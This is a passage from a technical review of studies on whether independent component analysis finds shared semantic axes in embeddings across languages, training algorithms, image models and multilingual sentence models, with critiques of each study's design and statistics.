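| the training texts have similar content | use different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents |
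| the same names and topics occur everywhere | remove names before matching the axes |
| the dictionary favours English and frequent words | match the axes with rarer words, or without English |

The matches cannot come from the algorithm alone, because fastText is trained without translations. *Ship* and its Japanese translation can fall on corresponding axes only if the two words are used similarly in their own texts. But the choice of algorithm could affect which similarities become axes. fastText also uses spelling, so a suffix such as *-logy* in English and *-logía* in Spanish could group the names of sciences in both languages, though this would not help match either language with Chinese.

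### Different algorithms for the same language

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed language differences by comparing English embeddings with each other. They trained the embeddings with five algorithms on samples of Wikipedia, then aligned them using Conneau and colleagues' method, which needs no dictionary.

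When the same algorithm produced both sets of vectors from different samples, the dictionary-free method matched at least 99.2 per cent of words with themselves. It matched none for any of the ten pairs of different algorithms, even when both used the same text. With 5,000 known word pairs, the Procrustes method matched between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. A good linear map therefore existed in every case, but the dictionary-free method failed to find it when the algorithms differed.

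This is encouraging for ICA, which could find the same axes in both algorithms' vectors if the map between them were exact. But a map can put nearly every word closest to its counterpart without being exact, and small errors in words with extreme values could still change some axes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues directly compared the axes of English fastText and BERT embeddings. They used 100,000 BERT vectors, each with 768 coordinates, from sentences in the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text. They paired each fastText word with all its occurrences in this sample and weighted each occurrence by 1/k, where k is the number of times the word appeared. Greedy matching produced 300 pairs of axes and left 468 BERT axes unmatched.

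The five best matches are the axes for first names, numbers, community, verbs, and ships and the sea. To display the top 100 matches, Yamagiwa and colleagues chose five high-scoring fastText words per axis and three random occurrences of each in BERT. Most of these occurrences also score high on the matching BERT axis. Choosing occurrences at random makes the comparison fairer than showing only the highest-scoring ones. The community axis is the least clear of the five, perhaps because its top words include *people* and *those*, whose meaning depends heavily on context.

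As with the seven languages, the correlations appear only in plots, so the good matches cannot be counted. The comparison makes it unlikely that the best-matched axes are a product of fastText alone, but it cannot rule out an effect of shared text, because both models were trained on English Wikipedia. They also share an important part of their training method, predicting words from their contexts.

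### Matching words with images

Comparing text models with image models, which learn from pictures, controls for more of what the text models have in common. Yamagiwa and colleagues took 100 images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs, and ran them through five models: ViT-Base, ResMLP-12, Swin-S, ResNet-18 and RegNetY-200MF. They then applied ICA to the vectors from each model's second-to-last layer.

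They used ViT-Base as the reference and matched the other models' axes to its axes by comparing the axes' scores for the same images. This left 276 ViT-Base axes with a match in all four other models. To match these axes with English fastText, they split the class names into words. For example, they paired each image in the class "king snake, kingsnake" with *king* and with *snake*.

One of the best matches is an axis for alcoholic drinks. Pictures of bottles and beer score high on it in ViT-Base, ResMLP-12, Swin-S and RegNetY-200MF, and *beer*, *bottle* and *wine* score high on the matching fastText axis. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that ViT-Base, ResMLP-12 and Swin-S aligned well with fastText, and that the alignment was much less clear when they used PCA.

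This evidence is weaker than it seems because of three features of the design. ViT-Base comes from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, so some agreement with words is expected. Yamagiwa and colleagues reply that other image models also align well with fastText, but they matched those models to fastText only through ViT-Base. The standard versions of the other four models also learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 named classes. People chose those classes and their names, so the models may agree with words partly because words defined their training task. Models trained on pictures without labels or captions would be a better test.

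The 100,000 images also provide fewer than 100,000 independent observations, because all the images in a class are paired with the same words. With 1,000 classes, chance correlations between image and word axes could have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The largest of the 276 × 300 = 82,800 correlations would then be about 0.14, compared with 0.06 in the earlier calculation for languages.

Even so, the image results make it less likely that the agreement comes only from fastText or from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. They cover only things that can be photographed, so they do not show whether axes for grammar or abstract ideas are equally widespread.

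### Similar texts, names and dictionaries

Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) found in *Lost in Evaluation* that about a quarter of the entries in the MUSE test dictionaries for five languages were proper nouns. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the MUSE training dictionaries, where the share may differ, to match their axes across languages. Two of their five best-matched axes are for first names and country names.

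Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested how much the translation of names depends on training the vectors on similar texts. They aligned German with English twice, first with vectors trained on the two Wikipedias, then with vectors trained on less similar texts, mostly web pages. The table shows the percentage of correct translations.

| training text | nouns | verbs | adjectives and adverbs | names |
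|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in both languages | 69.0 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| less similar texts | 64.0 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 37.6 |

Accuracy fell by 45 points for names but by only 2 to 7 points for other words. Similar content in the texts therefore seems to explain much of the agreement on individual names but little of the agreement on ordinary vocabulary. An axis for first names could still appear when the texts differ, because it requires only that names as a group differ from other words, not that *David* be closer to its own translation than to the translation of *Robert*.

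Methods that align languages without a dictionary can fail when the texts differ more. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić trained word vectors on European Parliament debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, using 1.1 million sentences of each. Conneau and colleagues' method aligned English with Spanish when the vectors for both languages came from the same kind of text, but its accuracy was close to zero when they came from different kinds. A simpler method, which used words spelled identically in both languages as its dictionary, still worked reasonably well in many of these cases, so the vectors must have shared some structure. Running ICA on them would show whether that structure includes the semantic axes.

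Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) report in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* that the MUSE dictionaries also favour frequent words. In the 12 dictionaries they studied between French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, most words appeared in only one of their inflected forms. On average, 299 of the 1,500 test words were forms of a word that also appeared in the training part. If the English dictionaries have the same overlap, some of the 1,500 words in Yamagiwa and colleagues' translation test were also forms of training words. This would help Procrustes more than ICA, which uses the training words only to pair the axes.

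A dictionary of frequent words could make languages look more or less alike than they are. Common words have better-trained vectors, which should raise the correlations. But the dictionary may contain few of the top words on an axis for a specialised subject, so the axis's true counterpart in another language could go unnoticed.

### Distant languages and small corpora

Researchers call two languages' embedding spaces isomorphic if they have the same shape, so that a linear map can turn one into the other. Søgaard and colleagues tested a strict version of this by linking each word to its nearest neighbours. The pattern of links for the ten most frequent English nouns differed from that for their German translations. Only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns had the same pattern as its Spanish translations.

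This test is much stricter than checking whether two languages share an axis. If the nearest neighbour of *boat* is *ship* in one language and *ferry* in the other, the patterns differ, even though the two languages could have almost the same axis for ships.

Translation accuracy gives a finer comparison. The table shows Søgaard and colleagues' results for Conneau and colleagues' method and for the method that starts from identically spelled words.

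| languages | no dictionary | identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

English has something in common with Greek, Finnish and Estonian, despite the scores near zero. Identically spelled words were enough to find a useful map, and in about one run in ten the dictionary-free method did about as well for these languages as for Turkish. The lower scores in the last column are more informative, but they may reflect differences in grammar, much smaller amounts of training text for some languages, or both. The Finnish vectors came from 12 million words and the Spanish ones from 363 million.

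Vulić and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by cutting the Spanish text to the size of smaller Wikipedias. They scored each translation as 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores 0.5. The table shows the average scores for Spanish and Basque, an unrelated language spoken in the same region.

| training text | English–Spanish | English–Basque | gap |
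|---|---|---|---|
| full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| equal size and similar topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| the same, with inflections removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that differences in training explain most of the variation between language pairs. The narrowing gap between their Spanish and Basque scores supports this less well than it appears to. Using training corpora of equal size and similar topics closed only about a sixth of the gap. Removing inflections closed much more, but only because it lowered the Spanish score by 0.130 and the Basque score by 0.016.

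The comparison with Quechua has a similar problem. When Vulić and colleagues reduced the Spanish text to about 400,000 words, the size of the Quechua sample, the score for Spanish fell below 0.1, about the same as for Quechua. This shows that too little text can ruin an alignment, but we cannot tell from scores so close to zero whether the languages themselves also differ.

Vulić and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from aligning two sets of English vectors, one trained on the full Wikipedia and the other on a smaller sample. The match became perfect for frequent words only when the sample reached a million sentences, and for infrequent words only at five million. With less text, even two English embeddings differ in shape. Spanish, Arabic and Japanese embeddings also aligned steadily better with English as the amount of training text in each language grew.

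A lack of text is unlikely to explain most of the unmatched axes in Yamagiwa and colleagues' seven languages. Five million sentences contain roughly 130 million words, and even the Hindi vectors were trained on well over a billion. For languages with much smaller Wikipedias, the amount of text could determine how many axes match. If ICA found few shared axes in Quechua, researchers would need to repeat the analysis on an equally small English sample before concluding that Quechua organises meaning differently.

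### Which meanings agree most

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) measured agreement on 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by comparing each word's relations to its neighbours with the relations among their translations. Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships agreed most, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts agreed less well. Languages with closer geographical, historical or cultural ties had more similar meanings.

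This seems to conflict with the best-matched ICA axes, which include plants, meals, and ships and the sea, but the two methods measure different things. An axis for plants can match if plant words score high in both languages, even if speakers of one language write about a particular plant as food and speakers of the other as medicine. Thompson and colleagues' measure would register that difference. ICA may therefore be better at detecting broad subjects that languages share than whether they organise those subjects in the same way.

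Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, report a pattern that only partly fits this reading. Using Wikipedia articles in 35 languages, they found that relations between words vary less across languages when the words belong to the same subject area than when they belong to different ones. Matching ICA axes one at a time would miss much of the variation between areas. But their finding suggests that meanings within a subject area can be quite similar across languages, and that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones.

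Lewis and colleagues also analysed English test essays by 38,500 people with different native languages. Because all the essays are in English, the comparison does not depend on a bilingual dictionary and is closer to evidence about people. In both kinds of text, meanings varied with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. These results favour partial agreement between languages over a single set of meanings common to everyone.

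### Translating between embedding models

More recent work on "universal geometry" compares models that represent a whole sentence or passage as a single vector. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's without using any texts that both models have embedded. Each model has an adapter that feeds its vectors into a shared network, which learns to place the two models' vectors for the same text close together.

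When vec2vec translated vectors from the Granite model into the spaces of two other models, the correct text was the closest match 99 per cent of the time for GTR and 95 per cent for GTE. A baseline that used optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, got almost none right. Yet its translated vectors for GTE had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct ones, nearly as high as vec2vec's 0.87. A high average cosine therefore does not show that individual texts correspond, probably because all the vectors in such a model point in broadly similar directions.

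These results show that different models can arrange texts in closely related ways. They do not show that the models have the same ICA axes, because vec2vec learns from both models together and its networks can apply nonlinear transformations. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the networks with linear transformations. Where a linear map is accurate enough, ICA should find many of the same axes in both models, and comparing the axes would be a simple way to test this. None of this is direct evidence about differences between languages, because models trained on similar texts could agree whether or not languages do.

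### An axis for the language itself

In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (May 2026), Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues looked for differences between languages inside multilingual models. They tested 25 embedding models on five tasks, one of which was to find the translation of an English sentence in each of ten languages. This task used up to 5,000 sentence pairs per language from Tatoeba, a public collection of translations.

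For each model and language, they ran a single ICA with 32 components on the English sentences and their translations together. They then subtracted each translation's scores from those of the English sentence and averaged the absolute differences on each axis. In models that translate well, one axis often had a much larger difference than the other 31. They call this a peak, and the axis appears to represent the language of the sentence.

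The two main studies analysed each language separately, which could not reveal such an axis. If every English word had the same extra value in some direction, subtracting the English mean would remove it. A joint analysis can find a difference between languages as well as the meanings they share.

Myntti and colleagues measured the peak with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all 32 differences are equal and approaches 1 when one axis accounts for the total. Across the 25 models, the rankings by Gini coefficient and by translation score had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the language. Part of this correlation probably reflects the divide between multilingual models and the roughly eight that are English-only. If those eight ranked last on both measures and the other rankings were random, the correlation would still be about 0.65.

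The peak also depends on how well translations agree on the other axes. Suppose English sentences score 1 on the language axis and Greek ones score −1, a difference of 2. If translations correlate at 0.9 on the other 31 axes and the scores are roughly normal, the average absolute difference on each of those axes is about 0.36. The table shows how the Gini coefficient changes when only that agreement changes.

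| correlation on the other 31 axes | difference on the language axis | difference on each other axis | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.02 |

A high coefficient can thus mean that a model gives translations nearly the same scores on every axis except the one for language. This would explain why the correlation with translation scores fell from 0.90 to 0.22 when Myntti and colleagues shuffled the Greek sentences so that they no longer matched the English ones. Shuffling would barely change the average difference on the language axis but would remove the agreement on the others.

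To check what the peaks represent, they looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring words on each axis. In one model's English–Finnish analysis, the words at one end of an axis included *quotations* and *perhaps*, and the words at the other end were Finnish, including the word for a Finnish translation. The axis separates the two languages, but its top words would be hard to interpret without knowing which sentences went into the analysis.

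The peaks were fairly reproducible. Myntti and colleagues ran ICA eight times on each of four models. The runs agreed closely on the peak axis in all ten languages for two models, in nine for another and in seven for the last. Using few components probably helped, since peaks were clearest with 32 or 64, while with large numbers either no peak appeared or ICA did not converge.

In other tasks, ICA found axes for other differences, such as that between questions and answers. For question–answer pairs within one language, the correlation between the peak and a model's score ranged from −0.16 in Persian to 0.76 in German. The axes ICA finds therefore depend on the texts analyzed as well as on the model.

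The agreement between languages in these models also comes partly from their training. LaBSE, for example, was trained on translated sentence pairs to give both sentences similar vectors. The fastText vectors are better evidence of what languages have in common because they were trained separately for each language.
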